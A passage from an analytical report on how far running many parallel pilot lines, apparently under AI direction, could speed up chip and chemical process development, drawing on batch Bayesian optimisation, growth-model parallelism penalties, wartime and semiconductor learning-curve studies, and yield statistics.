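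However, the start-up penalty fades only after enough rounds. When payoffs depend linearly on the options, Chan and colleagues' condition requires roughly as many rounds as machines. A company with 200 lines and time for only six rounds would fall far short of that. Chan and colleagues acknowledge that many real applications have far more machines than rounds, such as protein engineering, where a batch can hold a million sequences and take months to measure. Their condition comes from a worst-case guarantee, so the actual penalty may be smaller. They also found that deliberately varying the trials within a batch often helps.

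### Choosing a batch with a model

Engineers tuning a process often have a continuous range for each setting and only enough money for a few hundred trials. Bayesian optimisation is a common method for such problems, and self-driving laboratories use it to choose physical experiments. Ascia, Raponi and colleagues (2025), in *Feasibility-Driven Trust Region Bayesian Optimization*, give a plain account of the standard version, which chooses one trial at a time:

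1. Run a few trials spread across the whole range of settings.
2. Fit a surrogate model, usually a Gaussian process, to the results. It predicts the outcome at every untried setting and estimates how uncertain each prediction is. Settings close to a completed trial have predictions close to its result and little uncertainty.
3. Score the untried settings with an acquisition rule, which favours those that look good and those that are very uncertain.
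4. Run the trial with the highest score, add its result to the data and return to step 2.

A popular acquisition rule is expected improvement, the average amount by which a trial would beat the best result so far, counting a worse result as zero. A setting that has a 50% chance of cutting the defect rate by 10 percentage points, and otherwise brings no improvement, has an expected improvement of 5 points.

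Running the ten highest-scoring trials together is a poor way to choose a batch, because they often have almost the same settings. If two trials each have a 50% chance of a 10-point improvement but will succeed or fail together, the expected improvement from running both is 5 points, the same as from running one. If their outcomes are independent, there is a 75% chance that at least one succeeds, and the expected improvement is 7.5 points. Even an independent second trial with a 30% chance of the same improvement is better than a near-copy, because it raises the expected improvement to 6.5 points.

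Multi-point expected improvement applies this reasoning to a batch of any size. If b is the lowest defect rate so far, the value of a batch is the expected value of

max(0, b − lowest defect rate in the batch).

This is hard to calculate exactly for large batches. In *Parallel Bayesian Global Optimization of Expensive Functions*, Wang, Clark and colleagues (2016) estimate it by simulating many possible outcomes, then adjust all the trials together to increase it. An older shortcut, called Constant Liar, chooses one trial, assigns it a made-up result, refits the model and chooses the next. The made-up result removes the uncertainty around that trial, so the next one usually goes elsewhere. On four standard test functions, Wang and colleagues' method found better solutions than the shortcut. With larger batches, it also needed far fewer rounds than choosing one trial at a time.

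Avoiding duplicate trials does not remove the whole parallelism penalty, because engineers still cannot use the result of one trial to choose another that runs at the same time.

### How batch size affects the results

Most measurements of this penalty come from mathematical functions or computer models of experiments, where researchers can repeat the same search many times. They can compare batch sizes after the same number of trials, to see how much choosing trials with less information worsens the results, or after the same number of rounds, to see how much time larger batches save.

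*Scalable Batch Bayesian Optimization Via Subspace Acquisition Functions* (2024) reports tests with batches of 1 to 128 on 60 problems with 2 to 30 parameters. For a fixed number of trials, the results worsened only slightly as the batch size rose to 32, so the search was nearly 32 times as fast as running trials one at a time. The results got gradually worse between 32 and 128.

Other methods lose more even with small batches. In *tidyHEBO*, Zhukov, Shaburova and Antonets (2026) used 19 tasks from Olympus, a benchmark based on chemistry and materials experiments. They added up how far each search was from the best possible result over its whole course. Compared with single trials, the median task's total shortfall was 9% larger with batches of up to 2 trials, 10% larger with up to 4, 25% with up to 8 and 34% with up to 16. They recommend limits of 2 or 4, which makes sense when trials are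 expensive. A company with idle pilot lines and a deadline might well accept the 34%, because the larger batches generally took fewer rounds.

In a test on one difficult function with batches of up to 50, Ascia and colleagues also found that running one trial at a time made the fastest progress per trial, though larger batches still reached competitive final results. In *Local Constrained Bayesian Optimization* (2026), larger batches often made more progress per round and small ones more per trial, especially during the first 1,000 of 5,000 trials.

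*TRACE* (2026) describes a search for molecules in which the final results showed no clear relation to batch size. Each search used 1,000 trials in batches of 5, 10, 25 or 40, and those with 25 rounds did about as well as those with 200. However, the test covered only one type of task, with five runs at each batch size, and the paper warns against generalizing from it.

The number of rounds may explain some of the disagreement. In *Scalable Batch Bayesian Optimization Via Subspace Acquisition Functions*, the problems with 20 or 30 parameters had 1,024 trials after the initial sample, which allowed 32 rounds at a batch size of 32 but only eight at 128. The paper attributes the worse results of large batches to less frequent model updates. If that is right, each trial would probably be noticeably less useful in a pilot-line programme with time for only four to twelve rounds. But these comparisons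 fix the total number of trials, and a company with hundreds of lines could make up for part of this loss by running more trials in each round.

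## How growth forecasts count simultaneous effort

Forecasts of economic growth usually represent the parallelism penalty with a single number rather than modeling individual trials. They assume that progress depends on research effort raised to a power below one. With a power of 0.5, progress rises with the square root of effort, so 100 times the effort gives ten times the progress. If one team needs ten years to perfect a process, a hundred teams would need one year, but they would use 100 team-years of work instead of ten. The extra 90 team-years go to repeated experiments, coordination, and ideas that another team's results would have ruled out.

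Much of this modelling descends from *R&D-Based Models of Economic Growth* (Jones, 1995). Earlier models implied that growth would speed up as economies employed more researchers, and Jones argued that the record of industrialised countries contradicted them. In a common version of his model,

growth rate of technology = k × L^λ ÷ A^β

where L is research effort, A is the level of technology and k is a constant. The power λ (lambda) represents the parallelism penalty. At 1 there is no penalty, and lower values mean more wasted effort. The other power, β (beta), represents a different problem, that new ideas get harder to find as technology advances.

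Overlap between simultaneous efforts (a low λ) and advances getting harder to find (a high β) can each explain why ever more research has not made growth accelerate, and we can't tell which is responsible from the long-run record. For growth to stay steady, L^λ has to rise as fast as A^β, where L is research effort and A is the level of technology. This means λ times the growth rate of effort must equal β times the growth rate of technology. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* sets λ at 0.75 and β at 2.4, so if research effort grows by 4% a year, technology grows by 1.25%. But a λ of 0.25 and a β of 0.8 would produce the same history.

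The two versions give different forecasts only when effort jumps. If 100 times as many researchers started work tomorrow, progress would immediately become 32 times as fast under the first version and about three times as fast under the second. An AI-directed programme with hundreds of pilot lines would be such a jump, so a century of gradual growth is poor evidence about its effects.

### The values in use

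Davidson, the co-author of *The Industrial Explosion*, used a power of 0.7 in a 2023 model of how quickly AI could take over research and the rest of the economy. AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025), which forecasts when AI will automate coding and then AI research, uses about 0.5 for coding labour. Economists' statistical estimates of this power, λ, vary widely. A meta-analysis of published estimates found an average of about 0.2, some evidence of publication bias, and that the estimates depended on how each study measured research.

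| Power (λ) | Progress from 100 times the effort | Where the value comes from |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 times | No penalty |
| 0.75 | 32 times | *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* |
| 0.7 | 25 times | Davidson's 2023 model |
| 0.5 | 10 times | AI Futures Project, for coding labour |
| 0.2 | 2.5 times | Average of published estimates |

A planner who believed the second row would build the extra pilot lines, and one who believed the last row probably wouldn't bother.

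The choice matters for the forecasts too. According to *Increased Parallelization Penalty, All Else Equal, Adds 5 Years to Timeline*, Davidson's model reached full automation in 2040 with its best-guess settings and a power of 0.7. Lowering the power to 0.1 added about five years. The same change added two years with more aggressive settings, and more than five with conservative ones. (The 2040 date is itself out of date. AI Futures Project reports that the model gives the late 2020s or early 2030s once it takes account of recent AI progress.)

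AI Futures Project says that only some of the values in its forecast rest on data and that the rest are intuitive guesses. One uncertain value is how much faster AI research would go with unlimited coding labour. Its 90% range for this is 2 to 201 times.

Their model also has a separate penalty for experiments. It raises the computing power used for experiments to the power of 0.65, so 100 times the computing power counts as about 20 times. It then combines coding labour with experiments so that unlimited coders cannot make up for a fixed supply of experiments. This is a better guide to factories than a single figure for "effort", because a pilot line is more like an experiment than a coder. The exponent of 0.65 may therefore be the closest thing in these forecasts to a penalty for running more lines, although it describes tests of AI software and is a rough default.

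### Progress without a ceiling

A more basic problem with using a power law to describe factories is that it sets no limit on the speed of progress. With a power of 0.5, 10,000 times the effort makes progress 100 times as fast. The development programme of twelve six-week rounds would then take five days instead of 72 weeks, which is impossible because the first trial alone takes longer than five days.

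In *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, the economist Trammell (2026) objects to standard growth models on these grounds. He imagines engineers trying to make a robot factory produce each robot more quickly or cheaply. No number of additional engineers will double the factory's productivity in the next ten minutes, because they have to identify, implement and test improvements, probably over several rounds.

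Trammell proposes that useful research effort depends on whichever is scarcer, the effort itself or "parallelization technology", by which he means whatever lets people divide a project, work on the parts at the same time and combine the results. An accurate simulator of the robot line would count, because engineers could use it to test many changes at once. So would Anthropic's systems for coordinating teams of AI agents.

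He distinguishes three outcomes once AI automates research:

- If parallelization technology improves at least as fast as research effort grows, the standard forecasts still hold.
- If it improves more slowly than that, but faster than technology in general, growth still explodes but takes longer to do so.
- If it improves only fast enough to sustain ordinary exponential growth, automation may raise the growth rate without making it accelerate indefinitely.

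Trammell expects AI to bring a large one-time improvement, because new AI researchers can start with the same knowledge, without years of training, and can share code and experiment logs. He also thinks a shortage of research effort has usually been the tighter limit. If he's right, historical data can't reveal where the ceiling is, because economies have seldom been close to it. In a note, *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* suggests a milder version of the problem, in which a growing population of AI researchers might do the most parallelisable tasks first, so the power would fall as the population grew.

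Trammell thinks people have barely studied how much research can run in parallel. He suggests giving larger and larger groups of AI agents the same well-defined problem for a fixed time, to see when the extra agents start to duplicate work. Fixing the problem and the time would separate the parallelism penalty from the tendency of ideas to get harder to find. A chipmaker could run the same test with one, ten and a hundred pilot lines, but it would cost much more.

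### A company with one week

One online thought experiment on this question involves three imaginary AI companies that are trying to improve AI algorithms. All three can do the same total amount of computing.

| Company | Time | Researchers | AI chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| SlowCorp | 1 week | 800, of median quality | 500 million |
| NormalCorp | 1 year | 4,000, of mixed quality | 10 million |
| AutomatedCorp | 50 years | 200,000, equal to the world's best | 200,000 |

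The author guesses that NormalCorp would need at most about a tenth of its year to match everything SlowCorp achieved. AutomatedCorp represents a laboratory whose AI researchers think 50 times as fast as people, so one calendar year feels like 50 to them. The author argues that if having less time and fewer people harms SlowCorp so much, having more of both should help AutomatedCorp by a similar amount. The author's best guess is that AutomatedCorp would make progress about 20 times as fast as NormalCorp.

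SlowCorp closely resembles the parallel reply, with 50 times the equipment and about a fiftieth of the time. But the author asks readers to ignore any difficulty in splitting up the computing, and suggests imagining that SlowCorp's chips run 50 times as fast as normal ones. The comparison is therefore about how much time researchers have to think between experiments. The difficulty of splitting up work can't be ignored in a factory, because a fiftieth of the 72-week programme is ten days, too short for even one six-week trial.

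In the comments, one reader warns that 1,000 research groups might find the same 20 insights 50 times over, and considers a tenfold acceleration more likely than a twentyfold one. The author replies that even raising the number of workers to the power of 0.4, about the harshest penalty he or she has heard of, would make 50 times as many workers equivalent to about five times as many. AutomatedCorp's researchers also think 50 times as fast, and the penalty doesn't apply to speed.

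Other comments defend SlowCorp, noting that some searches run well in parallel, such as trying a huge range of settings in small experiments or improving designs through repeated variation and selection. One reader argues that SlowCorp seems helpless only because AI developers have adapted their methods to the present mix of people and chips. If they had always had vast amounts of computing and very little time, they would have built training methods that finish in a day and automated far more of the search through settings. The same seems true of factories. Engineers have designed today's pilot lines around a scarcity of machines and attention, so their record may understate what a programme designed for hundreds of lines could do.

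Small experiments can mislead, however. According to several comments, ideas that help a small AI model often fail in a large one, and one reader guesses that developers usually prove a new method at a hundredth of the final scale or larger. If a manufacturing process behaves the same way, hundreds of small lines could narrow down the recipes, but engineers would still need later rounds of testing on nearly full-size equipment.

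### Growth by copying factories

A forecast of industrial growth can omit the parallelism penalty if the economy grows by copying what it already has. A second factory making the same robot doubles the number of robots produced, whereas half the work is wasted when two teams make the same discovery.

Davidson and Hadshar reach their initial doubling time of about a year in two ways. First, they note that American manufacturers' buildings and equipment are worth about twice what the manufacturers produce in a year. If all that output were new equipment, the stock would double in two years. They think running factories day and night would more than offset the human labour this calculation leaves out, and that better control by AI could shorten the time by a further factor of two to four. After allowing for construction delays, they settle on a year or less.

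Their second estimate starts with a humanoid robot that costs $100,000 and does $240,000 worth of work a year, so it pays for itself in five months. They lengthen this to between one and two years because the robots would need new factories, and building those quickly costs more. They then shorten it to about a year because cheap AI labour would replace human engineers and managers. They trust this method less than the first.

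Davidson and Hadshar expect growth to speed up as producers gain experience. The published learning-curve estimates in their table vary widely. The last column converts each estimate into a learning rate.

| Sector | Doublings of output needed to halve cost | Learning rate |
|---|---|---|
| Chemicals | 1 to 10 | 7% to 50% |
| Computer and other hardware | 1 to 2.5 | 24% to 50% |
| Energy | 2 to 10 | 7% to 29% |
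| Other, mostly electrical | 2 to 5 | 13% to 29% |
| Robots | 1 | 50% |

The figure for robots comes from an investment firm that did not publish its raw data. Davidson and Hadshar also list 3 doublings for the whole economy, 2 to 10 for farming and 0.2 for Moore's law, the long-running improvement in computer chips. They conclude that the number of robots would probably double one to five times before its growth rate doubled.

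A reader objected that a superintelligent AI would learn more from each unit and so should have a steeper learning curve. Davidson replied that the AI would get a one-time gain and then follow the same slope. Suppose AI learns ten times as much from each robot as people do. After 1,000 robots, it knows what people would know after 10,000. At the 27% learning rate of solar panels, this lowers the unit cost once by about 65%, and each later doubling of output lowers it by another 27%. A permanently steeper slope would mean that AI's advantage per robot kept growing, from ten times to more than a thousand, and Davidson saw no reason to expect that.

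A one-time gain could still be very valuable in a ramp-up, because a process goes through it only once. If people need to run 100,000 wafers to reach the planned yield, an AI that learns ten times as much from each wafer would need 10,000 and, at the same rate of output, would reach it in a tenth of the time. This assumes that learning depends on the number of wafers. If it depends on the number of rounds, better analysis saves time only when it makes a round shorter or unnecessary.

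The reader also gave rope bridges as an example of unnecessary rounds. Modern engineers understand the physics well enough to build one that holds the intended weight at the first attempt, whereas an ancient culture might have needed a thousand failures. Davidson agreed that superintelligence might find equally large improvements in how people develop technology. He thought these could come as a massive one-time gain, or gradually, which would look like a steeper curve. Whether a new chip process can skip rounds depends on whether any theory is good enough to predict its faults before they appear on a wafer.

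### Growth with 2017 technology

Binder calculates his doubling time from input-output tables, which record what each industry buys from the others. The American tables for 2017 cover 402 industries, and companion tables list the equipment and buildings each one uses. From these he estimates the fastest rate at which a fully automated economy could grow if it used everything it produced to expand.

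A toy economy shows how halving productivity in one industry can slow overall growth by less than half. Suppose that in a year a machine can either make four tonnes of steel or turn four tonnes of steel into two new machines. If half the machines do each job, all the steel gets used and the number of machines doubles in a year. Now suppose a machine can make only two tonnes of steel a year but can build new machines as fast as before. Two-thirds of the machines then have to make steel, so the number of machines grows by two-thirds a year and doubles in about 16 months.

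The full calculation gives a doubling time of about a year, or well under two years if construction lags are included. Robots and computer chips are such a small part of total output that even a tenfold rise in their cost hardly changes the result. If the economy reinvests only half of what it produces, it doubles every 20 months. Growth starting from today's economy would be slower, because autonomous robots and the tools to make them are scarce. Binder estimates that electricity generation would take about four years to double and another two to double again. He doesn't expect shortages of raw materials to stop the process.

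Binder calls his use of 2017 production methods conservative, since an automated economy would surely find better ones. The assumption is conservative about total output, but it also leaves out the ramp-up that new methods would require. His result is a good reason to think that an automated economy could eventually run hundreds of pilot lines, but not that a new process would need fewer successive rounds of testing.

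Binder also does not expect technology to stay fixed for long. He thinks AI minds would greatly outnumber human ones within a few doublings and would transform production. The new processes they introduced would then have to go through the ramp-up that his calculation leaves out.

### An early sign from software

AI companies have already increased one kind of research effort very quickly. METR (2026), which measures what AI systems can do, examined how an eightfold rise in code output at Anthropic would affect research there. Research output would rise less than eightfold because coding is only part of a researcher's job. If researchers used to spend half their time coding, a standard economic model raises the eightfold increase to the power of 0.5, giving a 2.8-fold gain in total output. Every model METR tried gave a more than twofold gain, assuming that each line of code is as good as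 before and the code is no wordier.

Here, the power of 0.5 is the share of working time spent on coding, not an adjustment for duplicated work. The calculation also infers the gain in research from the amount of code, without measuring the research directly. It is still a useful warning that a large increase in one input can produce a much smaller increase in total output.

A factory would probably gain less, because each pilot-line trial needs machines, materials and weeks of processing, while programmers can run many software tests in minutes and copy a program for almost nothing. In the standard model, enough extra code can also make up for a shortage of other work, but in a factory no amount of analysis can replace the time a wafer must spend in the furnace. In the 72-week programme, completing each round's two weeks of meetings, analysis and waiting eight times as fast would cut the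 total to 51 weeks, making the whole programme only 1.4 times as fast.

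## What factory records say about learning and volume

A learning curve tracks cost against cumulative production, but it doesn't show that making more units is what lowers the cost. A factory that has made more units has also been running for longer, and its engineers have finished more trials. If volume alone lowered the cost, a hundred pilot lines could get through a factory's early learning about a hundred times as fast as one. They would help less if learning also depends on elapsed time, because extra lines add units and trials but not time.

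### Units, time or trials

Theodore Wright, an aircraft engineer, published the best-known early learning curve in 1936. The labour that went into an aircraft fell by about 20% each time the number built doubled. His hypothesis was about the average labour per aircraft over all those built so far, according to *An Analysis of Progress Curve Conceptual Advances and Progress Curve Uses*. If the first aircraft took 100,000 hours, the first two would average 80,000 and the first four 64,000. Thompson (2012) points out in *The Relationship between Unit Cost and Cumulative Quantity* that Wright was careful not to call this a learning curve and proposed three explanations for it.

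The records of a steadily growing plant can't separate the effect of units made from the effect of time. Suppose that cumulative output doubles every year and unit cost falls by 20% a year. The data fit a 20% fall per doubling and a 20% fall per year equally well. The difference would show only if output jumped. Multiplying cumulative output by 100 at once would cut unit cost by 77% if cost depends on doublings, but would not change it if cost depends on years.

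The Second World War produced jumps of this kind. American military production rose steeply, levelled off and then fell, mostly because of what armies needed, not what the equipment cost. Lafond, Greenwald and Farmer (2020) used this history in *Can stimulating demand drive costs down?* to estimate the two effects separately. Ford, for example, began making its M-20 armoured car in May 1943, reached 400 a month by September and had cut production sharply by the following spring, but labour hours per car kept falling.

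They had three sets of records. The second column below applies their estimates to a hundredfold rise in total output.

| Wartime records | Fall in cost from 100 times the output | Further fall per month | Share of the actual fall that went with time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labour per ship, aircraft or vehicle | 63% | 2.2% | 33% |
| Unit costs of more than 500 products | 22% | 0.4% | 60% |
| Contract prices | 39% | 0.4% | 54% |

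Lafond and colleagues conclude that experience and time contributed about equally to the fall in costs. This is fairly encouraging for parallel lines, because a large jump in output does seem to bring costs down sooner, though by less than Wright's 20% would suggest. The contract-price estimate is the weakest, because the effect of experience disappeared, with a wide margin of error, when they let each category of contract have its own time trend.

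These figures don't show that people learn by making units. "Experience" here stands for anything that grows along with a product's output, including research on how to make it, and Lafond and colleagues had no data on research for individual products. It can also stand for investment. They cite Thompson's 2001 study of Liberty ships, the cargo ships that American yards mass-produced during the war, which found that most of the rise in labour productivity came from additional capital. Jovanovic (1995) argues more generally that companies starting a new process train workers, assign extra engineers and get new equipment running, and that these costly efforts have lasting effects that can look like learning by doing.

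Evidence from chip factories points more clearly to deliberate trials. In *Process Innovation and Learning by Doing in Semiconductor Manufacturing*, Hatch and Mowery (1998) found that the learning curve came from deliberate efforts to raise yields and cut costs, not as an incidental by-product of volume. In *Accelerated Learning by Experimentation*, Bohn and Lapré (2011) say that chip factories test every process change before making it. In their data from one chip company, the output needed to raise yield by ten percentage points varied more than twentyfold. The reasons included better systems for running and observing experiments, and more resources for them at some times than at others.

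Bohn and Lapré also describe a company that had trouble copying a successful line's way of learning. Bekaert, a steel-wire producer, ran one of its production lines as a learning laboratory, and productivity on that line rose with the number of improvement projects its staff had completed. The company set up three more lines to learn in the same way, but they struggled with experiments and improved mainly through ordinary experience. Bohn and Lapré attribute this to the difficulty of managing scientific understanding and creativity. An AI that designed the experiments for all four lines might overcome that difficulty, but Bekaert had no way to test this.

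Knowledge spreads more easily in some settings. Lafond and colleagues report that workers on one shift passed what they had learned to workers on another in a car plant that Levitt, List and Syverson studied in 2013. But two shifts in one plant have far more in common than two separate production lines do.

### How many chips a trial needs

A trial is useful only if engineers can tell whether it worked, and for chips the usual test is yield. In the simplest model, defects fall on the wafer at random and a single defect ruins a chip. If a chip has area A and there are D defects per unit of area, each chip gets A × D defects on average, and the chance that it gets none is

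Y = exp(−A × D)

At 0.5 defects per square centimetre, a 1 cm² chip has a yield of 61% and a 4 cm² chip has a yield of 14%. If engineers cut the defect density to 0.1 per square centimetre, the yields rise to 90% and 67%. A pilot line that makes only small test chips can therefore reach a good yield long before it could make a large processor at a reasonable cost.

To compare two recipes, engineers need enough chips to tell a real difference from luck. Suppose that about half of all chips work, and that each one works or fails independently of the others. For an 80% chance of detecting a one-point rise in yield, at the usual 5% level of significance, each recipe needs

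n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × 2 × 0.5 × 0.5 ÷ 0.01² ≈ 39,200 chips

The 1.96 limits the chance of mistaking luck for an improvement, the 0.84 sets an 80% chance of detecting a real one, and the 0.01 is the size of the improvement. At 500 chips per wafer, each recipe needs about 80 wafers. The number of chips needed falls with the square of the improvement, so a ten-point rise needs only about 400 chips, which is less than one wafer. Volume therefore matters more as a ramp-up proceeds, because engineers fix the large faults early and the gains that remain near the end are small.

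Finding rare faults also takes volume. Engineers have to test about three million chips, or 6,000 wafers, to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one case of a fault that affects one chip in a million. A line making 1,000 wafers a month would take six months to produce that many, while a hundred such lines would need less than two days of output, plus the time those wafers take to get through the factory.

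Real wafers vary much more than these formulas assume, partly because defects cluster. A hundred defects scattered at random over 100 chips leave about 37 chips working. If the same defects fall in groups of ten, each group on a single chip, about 90 work. In *Noise and Learning in Semiconductor Manufacturing*, Bohn (1995) cites an example in which the variance in the number of defects is ten times what random scatter would produce.

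Bohn measured how this noise affects trials, using the yield of every wafer in batches from five chip factories. Engineers usually test a change by splitting a batch of about 25 wafers, treating half of them differently at one step and processing them all together at every other step. Bohn simulated these trials thousands of times by drawing wafers at random from the real batches, and calculated how often engineers would reject a real improvement if they simply chose the recipe with the higher average yield.

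| Factory and time in production | Misses a 3% improvement | Misses a 10% improvement | Batches for a 90% chance of detecting a 1% improvement |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, 3.5 years | 18.5% | 2.5% | 41 |
| G, starting up | 24.5% | 4% | 50 |
| A, 1.5 years | 36% | 11.5% | 148 |
| C, 1 year | 40% | 19.5% | 444 |
| B, unknown | 40.5% | 22.5% | 630 |

The improvements are relative, so a 3% improvement on a yield of 50% is 1.5 points. Most improvements after the first year were between 0.5% and 3%. At the worst factories, trials of a 3% improvement were only slightly better than tossing a coin, which would miss half of the improvements. Eighteen months into production, at 20 batches a week, factory A would have needed more than seven weeks of output for a single reliable test of a 1% improvement.

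Parallel lines suit this problem well because all 148 batches belong to one comparison, so running them at the same time loses nothing. Reducing the noise helps just as much. Two years later, factory A needed only 41 batches for the same test, which is equivalent to having 3.6 times as many lines. Some of the noise may come from handling mistakes, since one of Bohn's informants guessed that workers mishandled up to a third of the batches that needed special treatment. Careful AI supervision might prevent many of those errors.

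Bohn's data are more than 30 years old and all but one of the factories belonged to the same company, so his numbers are a poor guide to noise in a modern factory. They still suggest a limit to what Rapidus can gain from adjusting one wafer at a time. With three wafers in each half of the trial, the five factories would have missed a 10% improvement 6.5% to 34% of the time. Single-wafer trials are more useful for results that engineers can measure directly, such as layer thickness, than for small changes in final yield.

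### Pooling results from many lines

Whether a hundred small lines can act as one large experiment depends on how much the lines differ. Suppose a new recipe raises yield by one point, but lines running the same recipe typically differ by about three points because of their machines, air and water. If ten lines run each recipe, the difference between the two averages has a typical error of 1.3 points, which is larger than the one-point gain, however many chips each line makes.

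They can avoid this by running both recipes on every line and comparing them within each line, much as Bohn's engineers split their batches. The three-point differences between lines then cancel out, and they can pool the chips from all the lines.

Pooling results is harder when the recipe works better on some lines than on others. If its effect varies by about two points from line to line, averaging over ten lines leaves an error of about 0.6 points, and averaging over a hundred leaves 0.2. More wafers per line would not reduce either error, so a hundred small lines are better than ten lines each ten times as large. The full-scale factory will have its own machines, air and water, so the recipe may still do two points better or worse there than its average across the pilot lines.

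Accounts from the chip industry differ on how well learning transfers between plants. *Learning-by-Doing Spillovers in the Semiconductor Industry* (Irwin and Klenow, 1994) quotes IBM engineers who made the same memory chip in Germany and the United States. The two plants regularly compared the causes of lost yield in detail, and the engineers credited these exchanges, along with hard work, for rising yields at both. The paper also quotes a study of the Japanese industry, which concluded that learning transfers only partly, because yields often depend on conditions in a particular plant.

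A company can also learn from unplanned variation, through what Bohn and Lapré call natural experiments. Engineers measure the small differences that occur in ordinary production and check which ones go with higher yield. The data cost little and the samples can be very large. But when two settings drift together, their effects are hard to separate, and engineers can't use small drifts to predict the effect of a new machine.

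Evolutionary operation avoids part of this problem. Engineers make changes small enough that the output remains good, then move further in whichever direction works best. Factories have rarely used this method, according to Bohn and Lapré, but internet companies now use it constantly to adjust web pages. The method would suit many lines under common control, because each line could run slightly different settings and still make sellable chips.

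### Why results arrive late

Chip factories already run many trials at once. Engineers may have a weekly quota of, say, five ordinary experimental batches and two "hot" ones, which go to the front of the queue at every machine. Skipping the queue roughly halves the time a batch takes, but Bohn and Lapré say that even hot batches usually need more than a month from planning to analysis, so one factory could have 50 experiments in progress. The case for parallel pilot lines is overstated if it is based on the assumption that engineers now test ideas one at a time.

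Running overlapping trials produces results more often, but each result takes just as long to arrive. Suppose a batch takes 90 days to get through the factory and engineers start a new one every nine days. Once the first batch is finished, a result arrives every nine days, but each one comes from a decision made 90 days earlier. By the time engineers see the first result, they have already started nine more batches without it. Each fault that shows up only after another is fixed adds a further 90 days.

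Extra machines can shorten waits as well as allow more trials. Chip factories use the same expensive machine at several points in a process, and a large factory may have thousands of batches in progress, so batches spend much of their time queueing. In the simplest queueing model, a batch spends ten times its processing time at a machine that is busy 90% of the time, but only twice its processing time at one that is busy half the time. A company that built many lines and left them half idle would run fewer trials on each line but finish each round sooner. Loch and colleagues' calculations suggest that shorter rounds can be more valuable than more trials per round.

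The gain stops once the queues are gone. Hot batches already skip most of the waiting, so a pilot line with plenty of idle machines may not be much faster than a hot batch in an ordinary factory. Rapidus's single-wafer processing can save some more time, but each wafer still has to go through every step.

Engineers can also run a short-loop trial, which takes wafers through only the steps they want to study. To improve the etching of a wiring layer, they might coat blank wafers with metal, print and etch the pattern, and measure its width and electrical resistance a few days later. Hundreds of these loops can run in parallel without tying up a complete line. But a short loop won't reveal damage from later steps, so engineers still need to confirm the result on finished chips.

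Bohn and Lapré describe how engineers typically deal with an unfamiliar fault. They find where in the process it occurs, test ideas about its cause, try possible fixes while watching for side effects, and finally adjust the best fix. If each stage takes one 90-day round, the sequence takes 360 days. If ten-day short loops are enough to test causes and fixes, it takes 200 days. Extra lines would reduce these totals only if engineers used them to merge stages, for example by trying a fix for every plausible cause before knowing which is the real one.

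### Trials that cost output

In a working factory, trials take machine time away from production. *Learning and Process Improvement during Production Ramp-Up* (Terwiesch and Bohn, 2001) models this trade-off by treating learning as a series of deliberate experiments that reduce capacity in the short run.

Suppose a factory starts 1,000 wafers a week, has a yield of 40% and gives up a fifth of its capacity to trials for ten weeks. It loses the working chips from 2,000 wafers, the equivalent of 800 perfect wafers. If the trials raise the yield to 50%, the factory gains the equivalent of 100 perfect wafers every week afterwards and makes up the loss in eight weeks. The trials are less worthwhile if prices are falling quickly, because the lost chips would have sold for more than the ones that replace them. Bohn notes that new chips often sell at a premium early on, which also makes early yield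 more valuable.

Separate pilot lines remove much of this conflict because they run trials without taking machines away from production. This is a strong argument for building more of them, and it doesn't depend on AI. The drawback is that their results then have to work in another factory. Hatch and Mowery found that some of what engineers learn while developing a process is specific to the site, and that a company effectively loses this knowledge when it transfers the process. Appleyard, Hatch and Mowery (2001), in *Managing the Development and Transfer of Process Technologies in the Semiconductor Manufacturing Industry*, similarly conclude that introducing a process successfully depends on reproducing complex routines within the firm.

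Intel addresses this problem with a method called Copy Exactly. It reproduces the development line's machines, settings and procedures as closely as possible in each new factory, and restricts local changes even when they look like improvements.

Terwiesch and Xu (2004), in *The Copy-Exactly Ramp-Up Strategy*, explain why refusing improvements can make sense. During ramp-up, a factory does not yet follow its written recipe exactly. Engineers raise the yield by closing the gaps between recipe and practice, but each change to the recipe can open new ones. In their model, the best policy is to delay changes when the factory starts with little knowledge, learning is difficult, demand is growing steeply and the product will sell for only a short time. They show that under these conditions the amount of process change should not steadily rise or steadily fall over the life of the product.

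A company with hundreds of pilot lines would face the same choice on a larger scale. It could easily pool data from identical lines, but it would be testing only one recipe. If every line were different, it could test hundreds of recipes but couldn't easily tell whether a good result came from the recipe or the line. A sensible compromise is to copy one standard line everywhere and let each copy change only a few things, as long as it keeps running some wafers under the standard recipe for comparison.

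### Learning from other firms' output

Irwin and Klenow estimated how much chipmakers learned from one another. They used quarterly sales data from 1974 to 1992 for 32 firms and seven generations of dynamic random access memory (DRAM), the main working memory in computers. Costs fell by an average of 20% each time a firm's experience doubled. A unit of another firm's output added only about 0.3 times as much experience as a unit of the firm's own:

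experience = own total output + 0.3 × other firms' total output

A chip maker gained less experience from a chip made by a rival than from one it made itself, and it made little difference whether the rival was in the same country. Rivals still contributed a great deal, because together they had usually produced much more than any one firm. A firm that had made 10 million chips while its rivals made 40 million would have the equivalent of 22 million chips of experience, 12 million of it from its rivals.

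If all of these firms shared everything they learned, as lines under a single AI-directed effort could, each would have 50 million chips of experience instead of 22 million. At the 20% learning rate, this would lower each firm's cost by a further 23%. Full sharing helps, but even partial learning between rivals provides much of the benefit. By the same formula, a hundred equal lines that learned from each other only as much as rival firms do would have costs 67% lower than a single line, compared with 77% lower if they shared everything.

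These figures are optimistic for parallel lines because they rest on the assumption that costs depend on experience and not on time. The evidence for them is also indirect, because Irwin and Klenow had no cost data and inferred costs from prices and market shares using a model of competition. They also had no data on individual plants, so they couldn't measure how much one line learns from another within the same company. Nor could they tell whether the spillover came from engineers changing jobs, joint ventures or informal conversations.

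Experience was largely specific to each product. Irwin and Klenow found signs that learning carried over from one generation of memory chip to the next in only two of seven generations, and even there the evidence was weak. A company that had run a hundred lines of an older chip would have had a large advantage in making more of that chip, but probably little head start on its successor.

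## Adding small units instead of building bigger ones

A company with a hundred pilot lines could also use them as its factory. Numbering-up, or copying a small unit that already works, is attractive mainly because it can let a company skip part of the development programme. A chemical company moving a process from a flask to a large vessel usually has to prove it again at several sizes in between, because the process behaves differently at each size.

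### Why large vessels behave differently

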